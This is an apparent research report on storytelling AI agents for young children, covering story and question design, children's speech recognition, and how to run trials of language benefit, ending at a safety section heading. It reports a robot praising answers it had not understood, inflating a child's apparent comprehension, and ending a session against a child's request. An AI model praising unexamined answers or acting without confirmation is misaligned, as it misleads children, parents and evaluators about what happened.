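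*ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that teaches chosen words to children aged four to six by telling them short stories. *StoryPal* (He, Gastón-Panthaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for children aged four to seven that reads a book aloud through a speaker while the child follows in a printed copy. In *Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), children aged six to eight make up stories with an agent by moving toys around a board. The three systems give the model different amounts of freedom.

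| Step | ELLA | StoryPal | Tinker Tales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A model writes it in advance and researchers check it | A published book, whose text the user uploads | A model writes it during the session from the child's choices |
| First question | Written and checked in advance, asked after the story | Written live, asked during the story | Written live, following a script of question types |
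| Route from speech to model | Speech recognition, then text | The recording goes straight to the model | Speech recognition, then text |
| Follow-up | Two live questions after each of the two main questions | One live question, then a closing comment | The next question in the script |

### Choosing or writing the story

A published book has pictures to talk about and a plot that an editor has checked, while a generated story can teach a particular word and feature whatever the child currently loves. For ELLA, parents picked four words their child didn't know and listed the child's interests. The researchers prompted GPT-5 for a 200-word story in short sentences, with a problem and a resolution. The story had to define the target word in child-friendly terms and use it at least three times. The word appeared about seven times.

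ELLA's first stories were 350 words long and taught three words each, and sessions took 12 to 18 minutes. A story set in space introduced "moon", "crater" and "gravity" together, and children struggled to follow it. After watching this in families' homes, Antony and colleagues limited each story to one new word and chose familiar settings such as a playground. They also slowed the robot's speech.

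Parents said that abstract words such as "justice" were still hard to grasp, and that "sheriff" and "somersault" seldom came up afterwards. A designer could warn parents when they choose such words.

Writing stories in advance lets someone check them before a child hears them. The ELLA team read all 320 stories and the prepared questions, and removed a request for a child to demonstrate a somersault. *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction*, a 2025 paper on generating educational content for robots, also favours a hybrid approach that prioritises reliable and safe content. But ten children needed 320 stories for eight days, and at that rate a company with 10,000 customers would have to check 320,000. A shared library of reviewed stories, sorted by word and theme, would need much less checking, though children may not get the story they ask for, as happened to a four-year-old girl using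 ELLA who wanted one about a mermaid.

### Writing and placing the questions

When simply asked for a question about a story, a language model tends to produce the same few kinds. A study by He and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that defined the five CROWD types and gave three examples of each, generating 422 questions about 19 stories. With the basic prompt, 99% were wh- or open-ended questions. The longer prompt produced more variety, including 18% distancing questions and 10% recall questions. Raters also found the longer prompt's questions more thought-provoking (4.13 against 3.50 on a five-point scale) and about equally readable.

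The question types were less varied in real sessions. When 23 children read a book with StoryPal, 86% of the opening questions were wh- questions, and only 6 of all 336 questions asked children to recall something from earlier. It is safer to have ordinary code choose the question type and the model write the wording, as ELLA does. It always asks whether the child liked the story, then about an event in it, then about the new word in the child's own life ("Have you ever been in an apartment?").

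Other pipelines let a developer set the type and difficulty of questions. Yang, Shashidhar and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Question Generation for Assessing Early Literacy Reading Comprehension*, split a text into chunks, summarise it, and prompt a model for questions that draw on one chunk or several. When given an answer that education experts had chosen, the best model produced a top question that shared more wording with the experts' question than earlier methods' questions did (roughly 0.5 against 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match). This overlap is a useful check on relevance, but it doesn't show whether a four-year-old can answer the question.

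Vague invitations to add to a story work badly. In Tinker Tales, ten children added something to the story in 90% of replies when the agent asked what else the characters might do, and in all replies when it asked why the characters did something. When it asked "Would you like to add something to the story?", they contributed only 37% of the time, and many children declined. Questions about characters' feelings drew a contribution 62% of the time.

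Designers disagree about where to put questions. ELLA's early questions interrupted the story and confused children, so the team moved them to the end. But many of those questions were abstract, such as what would happen without gravity, and this may have caused the confusion rather than the timing. Parents in the StoryPal study liked the pauses, and one said they stopped her child from "zoning out". Xu and colleagues' scripted agent paused nine times and also improved comprehension. Asking everything at the end makes children remember more. One parent in the ELLA study said their four-year-old son found questions about earlier parts of the story hard. A sensible default is to ask a few easy questions during the story about what has just happened, and to keep the question about the child's own life for the end.

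Not every page needs a dialogue. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers develop AI-powered storytime tool to support children's literacy* reports that the StoryMate team learned to skip some pages because children may tire, and varied which pages it skipped.

### Following the child's eyes

A reading assistant can also use a child's gaze to decide when to speak and what to talk about. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollie, an assistant built for busy pictures with little or no text. An eye tracker checks every half second whether the child's gaze has settled on one area. If it has, Ollie talks about that area, then links it to another that is close by, similar in content or recently viewed.

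Twenty-two children aged five to eight tried both Ollie, which tracks gaze, and a version that spoke after a fixed three seconds about areas chosen at random. With gaze tracking, children looked at the first area for 6.5 seconds during the narration, compared with 1.7 seconds without it. They looked at the second area 54% of the time with gaze tracking and 35% without. Fifteen children preferred the gaze version and four preferred the other.

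Random topics are a weak baseline, and the two versions differed in both timing and topic, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also measured attention rather than language. Only 6 of the 16 parents said they would use Ollie, and the main worries were screen time and the loss of reading together. The kindergarten teacher who took part suggested that a child who stares at one corner of a picture might do better with the version that ignores the child's gaze.

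An animated picture can also prompt a child to say more. *Tellimation* (Cavez, Olszewski and colleagues, 2026) animates whatever a child leaves out when she describes a scene, for example by adding motion lines to a running boy she has only called "a boy". Twelve children added 46% of the missing details when they saw animations and 13% when they didn't. The system is for children of seven and over, but the idea could suit a younger child who freezes when asked a direct question.

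### Waiting for an answer

An agent needs two timers, one for how long the child may take to start speaking and one for how long she must be silent before the agent treats her as finished. ELLA sets the first to 10 seconds and the second to 1.5 seconds. If a separate program classifies her sentence as complete based on its words, ELLA waits only another half second.

An agent that replies too soon after a child pauses may interrupt, but one that waits too long seems not to have heard. ELLA's first version took about 10 seconds to respond, and children talked over it or lost interest. The team made the robot detect the end of a child's turn faster and start speaking before the software had synthesised the whole reply. It still cut off a six-year-old describing a roller coaster, just after she said "because it was so fun and". At other times it was too slow for a four-year-old, who looked to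 his parents for help.

Recordings can show whether the agent interrupts children and whether children know it has heard them. If transcripts of their answers often end in "and" or "um", the agent is interrupting. If children repeat themselves or turn to a parent, they probably don't know whether it heard them. ELLA tilts its head while it prepares a reply, and when a loose cable stopped the movement, one girl began repeating her answers. A device that can't move could play a short sound instead. StoryMate doesn't have to guess when a child has finished, because she holds down a button while she talks, though a three-year-old may let go too soon.

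Silence may mean that a child is thinking, is shy, didn't understand or spoke too quietly. One boy said StoryPal wasn't friendly because "she doesn't hear me", and recordings showed that he had been speaking very softly. StoryPal reassures a silent child, gives a hint and asks an easier question. When a child didn't say what the heroine saw from the mountain, StoryPal asked whether she saw her village or a forest, and the child answered. Children responded to 91% of these multiple-choice questions, compared with 75% of all questions.

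### Transcribing a small child's speech

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the child said. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) collects published rates for preschoolers. The last column of the table estimates how often the software would transcribe a four-word answer without a mistake, assuming that errors on different words are independent. At an error rate of 18%, that is 0.82⁴, or 45%.

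| Recordings | Word error rate, children | Word error rate, adults | Four-word answers without a mistake, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preschool classrooms, ages 3 to 5, older software | 57.8% | Not given | 3% |
| US preschool classrooms, with microphones worn by teachers and children | 15.0% | 14.7% | 52% |
| A second preschool set, ages 3 to 5 | 18% | 12% | 45% |

Errors tend to cluster in a few badly garbled answers, so probably more answers are transcribed correctly than the last column suggests. Many errors are also harmless, such as "boot in a water" for "boot in the water". But the better rates come from classrooms where a microphone was close to the child, and according to the review, speech recognition is still much harder in homes and noisy rooms. In its example, software got 60% of individual speech sounds wrong for toddlers recorded at home. In *End-to-End Joint ASR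 and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), software also did markedly worse on children than on adults in the same conversations.

Recognition of children's speech is improving quickly. Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues (2024), in *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that the best model got 60.3% of children's sentences right, ignoring small grammatical differences. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* describes a 2026 competition in which the best entries cut the error rate of the leading children's speech model by more than half. Entrants had to transcribe the words a child meant, so "eye doh-noh" becomes "I don't know". A reading partner also needs the intended words, because it is there to discuss the story, not to correct pronunciation.

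Developers can give the speech recognition software a list of words they expect. Janssens and colleagues found that this improved recognition in highly structured conversations. On the bear page, the list might include "boot", "river" and "heron". The software may then transcribe a mumbled "boat" as "boot".

StoryPal skips transcription and sends the recording straight to the model, which might preserve hesitation and tone. But faults are then harder to trace, because the developer has no transcript showing how the model interpreted the child's speech. A separate transcription would be useful for checking.

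### When a right answer is misheard

At home, ELLA sometimes implied that a child's correct answer was wrong. It also missed answers, and once said goodbye and shut down after a girl had asked for another story. These errors were especially common when other people were talking, because ELLA couldn't tell speakers apart. Families moved the robot to a bedroom or hushed siblings.

Even a fairly accurate system will often correct children wrongly. Suppose a child answers 60% of questions correctly, about the rate with StoryPal, and the software garbles 15% of her right answers so badly that they look wrong. Out of 100 answers, 40 are wrong and 9 are right but look wrong. If the agent corrects all 49, the child's answer was right in nearly one in five of those corrections.

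Small children can take a speech recognition error as a personal rejection. After one such error made him miss a story, a four-year-old said he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me". Older children can sometimes fix the misunderstanding. When the Tinker Tales agent misheard a child's description of a lion and asked "Lion is a liar?", the child corrected it. Repeating the misheard words gave the child something to correct, but a three-year-old might just accept them.

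The software should sort answers into right, wrong and unclear. Under StoryPal's instructions, the model responds to an unclear answer as it would to a wrong one. It acknowledges the child's effort, gives a hint without revealing the answer, and asks the question again more simply. This works well because a child whose unclear answer was right gets a second chance and isn't told she was wrong.

The opposite error, praising a reply that doesn't show understanding, is harder to spot because the session sounds cheerful. ELLA told one boy "Good question" when he hadn't asked one and the researchers couldn't make out what he had said. In another session, an older sibling whispered the answers, the six-year-old repeated them, and the robot praised her, so anyone reading the log would think her comprehension was excellent.

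### Replying without taking over

StoryPal's replies follow most of the PEER sequence, but end with a new question that is harder if the child was right and easier if she was wrong. After a wrong first answer, 65% of children's second answers were correct. Some of those second questions offered two choices, which a child can guess correctly half the time, so the figure doesn't prove that the hints taught anything. After a right first answer, 54% of answers to the harder question were correct, which suggests that the model raised the difficulty. Easier questions matter most for children with weaker language, who gained less from the chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested in Beijing.

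Language models tend to talk too much. In Tinker Tales the agent averaged 32 words a turn and the children 15, so the children produced about a third of the words in an activity meant to make them the storytellers. StoryPal's prompts ask for "brief and concise" output, but a developer can't easily check whether a reply meets that standard. Code can easily enforce a limit of, say, 20 words and one question per reply, and log the child's share of the words.

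Children also give answers unrelated to the question, and StoryMate gently redirects them. If a child says she doesn't like cinnamon cookies, it agrees that they taste awful and returns to the question, according to Northeastern University. Replying "You don't like cinnamon cookies!" would acknowledge her remark just as well without implying that the software has tasted them.

An agent should sometimes follow up on a child's remark instead of steering the child back to the story. After a story about an axolotl who showed gumption, a four-year-old asked ELLA to wait while she fetched her own toy axolotl. ELLA asked its next question while she was out of the room, then talked over her when she came back to show the toy. A more responsive agent could have asked whether her axolotl had gumption too, giving her a reason to use the new word.

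### Children with two languages

In the StoryPal study, bilingual children, most of whom spoke Spanish at home, were about as accurate as English-dominant children (59% against 62%), but they answered less often and more briefly (3.5 words per answer against 5.8). The gap in length was widest on questions about their own lives (2.9 words against 6.5). The bilingual children were older on average, so age doesn't explain these differences. But they came from poorer families and did the session at a community centre, so language may not be the only cause.

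StoryPal spoke only English, and He and colleagues suggest telling children that they can answer in either language. An agent that tells them this must be able to recognise both languages. A recogniser set to English may turn "el río" into English nonsense, and the agent would then treat a good answer as a bad one.

Storio, an e-book for children learning English as a foreign language, has a bilingual agent called Mia. Xiao, Lin and colleagues tried it with 17 children and gathered feedback from 19 parents and two educators. They report that Mia helped children speak and stay engaged, but they used Storio as a design probe, a prototype meant to draw out reactions, so their results aren't a measure of learning. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* provides better evidence for the general approach. In that trial, a bilingual agent improved story comprehension more than untrained parents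 did.

### Following up and returning to the story

A model that keeps asking follow-up questions can make a child forget the plot. StoryPal limits the model to one follow-up, then prompts it to comment on the child's answer without asking anything else. If the answer is still wrong, the comment includes the correct one, so the child goes back to the book knowing what happened. ELLA can ask seven questions after a 200-word story: one about enjoyment, three about the plot and three about the new word. That seems like a lot, and some parents noticed that sessions began to feel like a task once children knew the format.

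Ordinary code, not the language model, should count the turns and decide when to resume the story. Tinker Tales is looser and lets the model work through a branching script and issue a marker when it has finished. This leaves room for side questions, but the session then depends on the model keeping track of its place in the script. In any design, the agent should confirm a decision that is hard to undo. For example, the girl's robot should have asked "Shall I stop now?" before it shut down.

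### Eight days with ELLA

In ELLA's home trial, ten children kept the robot for eight days and could hear up to four stories a day. On average, they used it on 5.9 days and heard 13.9 stories, though one child heard 4 and another 30. A session lasted just under six minutes. Parents mostly blamed lack of time for missed days, and one said her daughter grew bored and frustrated with daily use.

Afterwards the children recognised 2.8 of their four words on average, a gain of 2.6. Because the trial had no comparison group, the robot's effect can't be separated from that of the parents, who had chosen the words and were often in the room. The test may also have overstated the gain. If each item offered four pictures, as in the Peabody test, guessing alone would average one correct answer out of four, yet the average beforehand was about 0.2. Perhaps the children declined to guess at first and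 were more willing to a week later.

Children's replies were about 0.9 words longer in the second half of the trial than in the first. The researchers had told families that full sentences would help ELLA respond, so some of the increase may come from children adapting to the machine.

### One answer, two replies

Suppose the page reads, "Bear slipped on a wet stone. Splash! His red boot fell in the river." The agent asks a four-year-old why Bear's foot is cold, and she says, "It go in the water." She names the right event, but "it" could mean the foot or the boot, and she hasn't linked the event to the foot being cold.

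A poor reply would be: "Great job! That's right, Bear's foot is cold because he slipped on a wet stone and his red boot fell off into the river, where the current carried it away. Have you ever lost something important? How did you feel?" This praises an answer the agent hasn't understood, then gives the whole explanation, leaving the child nothing to add. It uses 40 words to answer her five and ends with two questions at once, neither about Bear.

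A better reply is "Yes, something went in the water! What fell in?" This is true whichever thing she meant, changes "go" to "went" without correcting her, and asks for the one missing detail. It would also still make sense if the software had mistranscribed her words as "eagle in the water". With the poor design, the model might have told her that there was no eagle.

If she says "boot", the agent can finish with "Bear's red boot! It fell in the river, so now his foot is cold," and turn to the next page. The word "so" adds the causal link she left out, and the sentence is short enough for her to repeat. If she says nothing, the agent can ask whether it was Bear's hat or his boot. Nobody has compared these two replies in a test, but the better one follows StoryPal's rules more closely.

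### A checklist for designers

Most of the evidence for these items comes from studies of 10 to 23 children, so the items are starting points to test with a particular product.

- Teach one new word per story. Children lost the thread of ELLA's longer stories with three.
- Have code choose the question type. Left to choose, StoryPal's model opened with a wh- question 86% of the time.
- Ask something specific. In Tinker Tales, narrative questions drew contributions in at least 90% of replies, and an open invitation in 37%.
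- Give the child about 10 seconds to start, and show that the agent is working on a reply. When ELLA's head stopped tilting, a girl kept repeating herself.
- Treat an unclear answer as unheard, never as wrong. ELLA's recognition errors led it to correct children who were right.
- After silence or a wrong answer, offer two choices. StoryPal's children responded to 91% of such questions.
- Limit the length of replies and log the child's share of the words. The Tinker Tales agent said twice as much per turn as the children.
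- Test recognition in every language the child may use. StoryPal's bilingual children gave much shorter answers in English.
- Cap the follow-ups, and ask before ending a session. ELLA shut down on a child who wanted another story.

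## How to test whether a storytelling AI helps language

An agent can pass every item on that checklist without improving children's language. Testing whether it helps means comparing children who use the agent with similar children who don't, and most of the decisions that make the comparison trustworthy come before any child hears a story. Suppose a company has built a language-model agent that reads picture books at home with children aged three to six, and wants to print "helps your child's language" on the box.

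### What the claim means

The claim that a storytelling AI "helps language" could mean that it helps more than no story, more than the device the child already has, or as much as an adult reading with the child. Testing each one requires a different comparison group.

| Claim | What the comparison children do | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than nothing | Carry on as usual | The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero |
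| Better than the current device | Hear the same books for the same minutes from that device, such as a narrated e-book | The whole interval is above zero |
| As good as an adult | Hear the same books for the same minutes from an adult | The whole interval is above a limit fixed in advance, such as −0.2 |

The trial in the top row has a passive control, which makes its claim the easiest to support. A stricter trial would use an active control, such as a drawing app that is also new to the families. However, even shared reading did only slightly better than active controls in the meta-analysis by Noble and colleagues.

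For the bottom row, the company has to decide which adult to compare the agent with. The child's own parent, reading as she normally does, is a better comparator than the scripted adult in Xu and colleagues' bear experiment. The researchers can film a few sessions to see what she does. If the company wants to say that its agent matches a *trained* adult, it must first train the parents for more than an hour, because shorter training has shown no reliable benefit.

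### Choosing and timing the tests

The company should name one primary outcome before the trial starts. If the AI has no effect and the researchers test four unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is about 19%.

A trial of whether a storytelling AI helps language should use general language skill as its primary outcome. A trial of NELI Preschool, a 20-week programme of shared reading and guided play for three- and four-year-olds in English nurseries, offers a model. The National Foundation for Educational Research's *A randomised controlled trial of the effectiveness of the Nuffield Early Language* (2025) sets out how the evaluators will combine expressive and receptive subtests from two language assessments into a single score, so that a chance gain on one subtest isn't enough to show that the programme works.

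Story comprehension and learning of the book's words are useful secondary outcomes because they show whether the agent works as a reader at all. Researchers can test comprehension on the day of the reading, but they should test the words that day and again about a month later, because young children forget many of them.

The child's own talk is harder to measure fairly, because sessions with the agent produce hours of recordings and the comparison children have none. The researchers could instead ask every child to tell a story from a wordless picture book, with no device in the room. Whoever gives the tests shouldn't know which group the child is in. Repeating the general language test six months after the programme would show whether any gain lasts.

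### Showing that the agent is no worse than an adult

An ordinary trial is designed to detect a difference between two groups. A small one will usually find none, and a company can then announce that its agent is "as good as a parent". A non-inferiority trial instead starts from the assumption that the agent is worse than the adult by at least some margin, and the data have to rule that out. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be on the favourable side of the margin.

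Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations and the agent's group scores 0.05 lower than the adult's. The agent passes if the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.09 and fails if it runs from −0.30 to 0.20, although the difference isn't statistically significant in either case. It would also fail with Xu and colleagues' interval, roughly −0.43 to 0.35.

The number of children needed in each group follows from a formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, with an extra term for what the researchers know about each child beforehand:

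n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − R²) / m²

Here 1.96 comes from the two-sided 95% interval and 0.84 from 80% power, meaning that an agent truly equal to the adult would pass four times out of five. The test's standard deviation is σ, which equals 1 when the margin, m, is in standard deviations. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that children's scores before the trial explain. Without a baseline test R² is 0, so with a margin of 0.2:

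n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 children per group

Much of the spread in final scores comes from differences between children that existed before the trial, and a baseline test lets researchers adjust for them. If baseline scores explain 63% of the variance in final scores, the trial needs about 145 children per group (392 × 0.37) instead of 392.

A figure of 63% is achievable but optimistic. The NELI Preschool evaluators assumed correlations of 0.81 and 0.75 between tests before and after the programme, based on earlier trials. Squaring these gives 66% and 56%, which would mean 135 or 172 children per group. In *An Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis to Support Power Analyses*, Brunner, Stallasch and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier score on the same measure and family background together explained only about 34% of the variation in verbal skills in four large German samples of preschoolers.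 Longer gaps between tests probably account for some of the difference. A company without its own pilot data should plan for about 34%.

All these numbers are also for an agent that is exactly as good as the adult. The version of the formula in Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* subtracts any true shortfall from the margin before squaring the result, so a trial must be far larger to show that a slightly worse agent is within the margin.

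| Children per group, margin of 0.2 | No baseline test | Baseline explains 34% | Baseline explains 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent truly equal to the adult | 392 | 259 | 145 |
| Agent truly worse by 0.05 | 697 | 460 | 258 |
| Agent truly worse by 0.10 | 1,568 | 1,035 | 580 |

Families also drop out. The NELI Preschool plan allowed for losing 23% of children, not counting whole nurseries that withdrew. At that rate, a trial must recruit about 190 children per group to finish with 145.

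Trials in nurseries need even more children if researchers assign whole nurseries to one group or the other, because children in the same nursery tend to score alike. Brunner and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the variation in verbal scores is between centres. With 20 children from each nursery, the sample must then be 3.85 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.15), so a trial that needed 392 children per group would need about 1,500 per group, from about 75 nurseries. Their figures come from Germany, and they advise caution in applying them elsewhere.

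### How much worse is acceptable

The margin matters more than any other number in the trial, because a wide margin lets a poor agent pass. According to Sealed Envelope, it should be the largest difference people would accept in practice, and no larger than the smallest benefit the established option reliably provides.

This rule can be applied when the comparison is a trained adult, because Dowdall and colleagues found gains of 0.41 in expressive language and 0.26 in receptive language, with lower confidence limits of 0.20 and 0.12. A margin of 0.2 therefore only just satisfies the rule for expressive language. It breaks the rule for receptive language, where an agent could pass while providing only a quarter of the average benefit.

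In medicine, researchers often choose a margin that preserves some fraction of the older treatment's effect. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found that the median fraction was 50%. Preserving half the effect gives a margin of about 0.2 for an effect of 0.41, and 0.13 for an effect of 0.26. The smaller margin raises the sample from 392 children per group to 928, but the better baseline test reduces that to 343.

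The margin should be even stricter for children with weak language. West, Lervag and Birchenough (2024), in *Oral language enrichment in preschool improves children's language skills*, found that an adult-led programme improved language by 0.26 overall but by 0.16 among children who started behind. With a margin of 0.2, an agent could pass the test without improving these children's language at all.

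If the comparison is with an ordinary parent, the rule for setting the margin can't be applied, because no trial has measured what ordinary reading adds over no reading. The company then has to justify its margin by what families would accept. Medical researchers often don't explain their margins either. Only 17% of the 273 margins in the review were based on earlier evidence about the established treatment. In a 2026 conference talk, Phillips set out the case against trials that use such margins, including the arguments that the margin is "essentially arbitrary" and that patients want better treatments, not slightly worse ones. The objection has some force at bedtime, because the parent gains a free half-hour and the child bears any loss.

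The company should also state the margin in test points. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, compared 197 studies of early reading programmes in poorer countries and found that one extra word read per minute was worth between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations also covers fewer points among similar children, whose scores vary less.

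An agent can also pass because the trial is weak. If the test is too easy, or if families hardly use the agent and parents hardly read, the groups will score alike. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that it is a topic in the European Medicines Agency's planned new guideline. The draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until the end of May 2026. The simplest safeguard is a third group that gets no extra reading. If children who read with an adult don't do better than this group, the trial couldn't have detected a bad agent. The third group makes the trial 50% larger, but it also allows researchers to test whether the agent is better than no extra reading.

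### When the novelty wears off

A child may listen closely to a talking bear for a week because the toy is new. *Social Robots for Language Learning* (Rianne van den Berghe and colleagues, 2019) reviews 33 studies of robots that teach language. Three that taught words to preschoolers over several sessions found limited learning, while three that used a single session had more promising results, according to Education Next's *Robots Are Teaching Language Skills, But Are They Any Good?*. The reviewers suggested that novelty might explain part of the robots' effect.

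Comparing three studies with three others gives thin evidence, and the studies could have differed in the words, the robots and the tests. But the risk is serious enough that the trial should last at least two or three months, and the software should record how many sessions each child starts and finishes each week. If use falls by half after the second week, a gain measured in week one is a poor guide to what a family will get for its money. The review also found that robots improved children's engagement and motivation more clearly than their learning, so a child's continued enthusiasm isn't proof of learning.

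### Whether parents read less

The instructions researchers give families determine whether the trial accounts for the agent replacing shared reading. If researchers schedule sessions with the agent in addition to the normal evening routine, parents have little reason to read less, and the result will overstate how much the agent helps language in ordinary use. If they let families use the agent as they like, the difference between the groups will include any loss from reduced reading.

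Even then, researchers need a log of how often adults read to the child to interpret the result. Suppose the agent adds 0.15 to a child's language score, but her father stops reading to her on most nights, which lowers it by 0.10. The trial will show a gain of 0.05. Without the log, the company would conclude that its agent teaches badly, when the better remedy might be to have the agent invite the father to join in.

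Both groups should keep the same kind of evening log that a family can use at home, for a week before the trial and a week each month after that. Researchers can also use an existing questionnaire. Guevara (2020), in *Effects of early literacy promotion on child language development*, enrolled 120 newborns from low-income American families in a trial of giving out books early. At 6 and 24 months, the trial measured reading at home with a scale and the children's language with a separate standard test.

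### Children who start behind

A storytelling agent may help only fluent children, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues found for story comprehension in Beijing. The average effect would not show this. If half the children have weak language, detecting a difference in benefit between the two halves takes four times as many children as detecting an average benefit of the same size, because the estimate of the difference is half as precise.

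Few companies could afford that. It is cheaper to screen children first, recruit more low scorers and report their result separately with its own confidence interval. The NELI Preschool trial does this by analysing the lowest-scoring children in each class as a group. If the company can't recruit enough of these children, it should not market the agent to parents of children with language difficulties.

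Such children can still take part in the design. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a language-model robot that a team in Finland tested repeatedly with seven educators and 13 children aged five and a half to six and a half who had language vulnerabilities. The team assessed the data-protection risks before starting and designed the game so that a child never had to share anything personal. If a child changed the subject, the model steered her back, which protects privacy but also stops the robot from following her interests. Testing with 13 children can reveal that a robot misunderstands them, but the group is far too small to show that it teaches them anything.

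### Reading the transcripts

A trial can show that an agent failed without showing why. To find out why, two people should read the same random sample of exchanges while listening to the recordings, and answer the same questions about each one. Did the software transcribe the words the child meant? Did the agent's reply respond to what the child meant? Did the agent correct a child who was right? The two reviewers should work separately before comparing answers, so that the company can see how often they agree.

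A sample of 200 exchanges is usually enough to find a common fault. If 10% of them contain a wrong correction, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The company should draw the sample at random, because staff remember the sessions that were funny or went very badly. It should also report results separately for younger children and for children with weak or accented speech.

### After a model update

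Unlike a printed book, a storytelling AI may change during or after a trial. A trial that measures children's general language can take most of a year, and the supplier may replace the model more than once in that time. The new model might be more capable but still talk for longer, interrupt more or ask easier questions.

The company should keep one version fixed during the trial if it can, and otherwise log which version each child heard. Repeating the full language trial for each update would be impractical, so afterwards the company can play the same few hundred recorded answers to every new version and have people rate the replies as before. If the ratings don't fall, the old result probably still applies. If a new version asks different kinds of questions or gives much longer replies, the company should run a short trial of story comprehension before repeating its claim.

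### Registration and who pays

Before it sees any results, the company should publish a plan that states the claim, the primary outcome, the margin and its justification, the sample size and the groups it will analyse separately. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of reporting in major medical journals, recommends justifying the margin at the planning stage and explaining any later change. The NELI Preschool plan has a version history that gives the date and reason for its one revision, so readers can check that the plan wasn't changed to suit the results.

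Someone other than the developer should run the trial. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same educational programmes and found effects 1.7 times as large when the developer had carried out or paid for the study. At that ratio, an effect size of 0.34 in a company's trial would be 0.20 in an independent one. The paper also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, which is harder to do when the trial plan is published in advance. The programmes were for schools, so the ratio may not hold for talking toys, but toy developers have the same incentive to report good results.

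### How many studies come close

Few studies of AI with young children would meet these standards. In *Applications of generative AI in early childhood education*, Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin (2026) found 29 empirical studies published between December 2022 and July 2025.

| Feature | Studies out of 29 |
|---|---|
| 35 or fewer participants | About 20 |
| Only self-reported measures | 12 |
| Randomised controlled trials | 5 |
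| Only objective measures | 2 |

None of the five randomised trials appears to have tested whether AI improves children's general language. Two were about teachers writing plans for pupils with autism, one taught autistic children to identify emotions, one studied how children repair misunderstandings with an AI, and one examined whether children think an AI has a mind. The largest study of children had 119 participants, too few to test against a margin of 0.2. Most studies lasted between half an hour and a few weeks, and the reviewers warn that the benefits may reflect early enthusiasm.

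One study of 35 children found no significant difference between an AI and a human partner, but the AI could still have been much worse. With about 17 children in each group, the margin of error without baseline scores is around 0.66 standard deviations either way. The reviewers still take the result as a sign that AI can provide comparable support in structured settings.

An older review, *Scaffolding Reading Development with Artificial Companions*, found 19 studies of conversational agents and robots that supported reading, published from 2013 to 2023, and described their abilities as promising. The children were aged 2 to 17, so the evidence for any one age is more limited, and most of that decade came before language-model agents. Newer trials, such as *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* and the one by Zeng and colleagues, are better because they combine random assignment with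 delayed tests, but neither establishes a benefit for general language.

### Published standards

Buyers can look for an outside judgment, but the available frameworks mostly help them ask questions. The most detailed is UNICEF's *EdTech for Good Framework* (2026), which was first launched in 2024 and has been used to assess more than 1,000 products. Under the framework, stronger claims, such as improved learning, should have stronger and more direct evidence, and the evidence should fit the current version of the product. Reasons to evaluate again include product updates and new AI features.

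An optional scoring guide gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether there is evidence, then up to 0.5 each for being specific, concrete, current, credible and suited to the product's maturity and context. UNICEF says the framework is neither a ranking nor a pass-or-fail certificate, and leaves the thresholds to whoever adopts it. One ministry could therefore approve an agent on evidence that another rejects.

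For apps aimed at children from two to about six, ISTE, an association for educators who use technology, recommends a rubric called AIMS-E that checks whether the design supports learning. The Open University's *EdTech evidence* groups such frameworks under efficacy, effectiveness, equity, ethics and environment. A rubric can help a parent reject a distracting app in ten minutes, but only a trial can show that children learned from an app.

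### A protocol in three levels

Before release, the aim is to show that the agent can hold a conversation and that children follow the story.

1. Write down the claim, the comparison group and the primary outcome.
2. Try the agent with at least 20 children, including some with weak language and some who speak another language at home.
3. Audit 200 random exchanges, and fix the commonest fault before testing again.
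4. Compare story comprehension with a narrated version of the same books. About 63 children per group can detect an effect of 0.5, roughly what questions added in the bear experiment.
5. Claim only that children understood the stories better, if they did.

In the first months at home, the aim is to learn what the agent does to the family's evenings.

1. Give it to a random half of the families now and to the rest three months later.
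2. Let families use it as they like, and have both groups log adult reading for one week a month.
3. Plot weekly use to see whether it falls once the novelty has gone.
4. Test the books' words on the day and a month later.
5. Replay the recorded answers after every model update.
6. Redesign the agent if adult reading drops and the children's language doesn't improve.

Before claiming a language benefit, the aim is a result that an outsider would believe.

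1. Publish the plan, and have an independent team run the trial and report it whatever it finds.
2. Include a group with no extra reading, and add a group with unscripted parents if the claim is that the agent matches them.
3. For a margin of 0.2, finish with about 260 children per group, or about 145 if pilot data show that baseline scores explain 63% of the variance.
4. Run it for at least three months, with a general language test before, after and six months later.
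5. Report children with weak language separately.
6. State the result in test points as well as standard deviations, with its interval, the model version and the change in adult reading.

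## Safety tests and laws for storytelling AI

Language trials measure what children learn from an agent's stories, while safety tests examine how the agent replies to other things a child might say when alone with it, such as asking where the matches are or telling it that she loves it. Most published tests concern toys, but a story app or smart speaker running the same kind of language model could fail in the same ways.

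### Sexual and dangerous content

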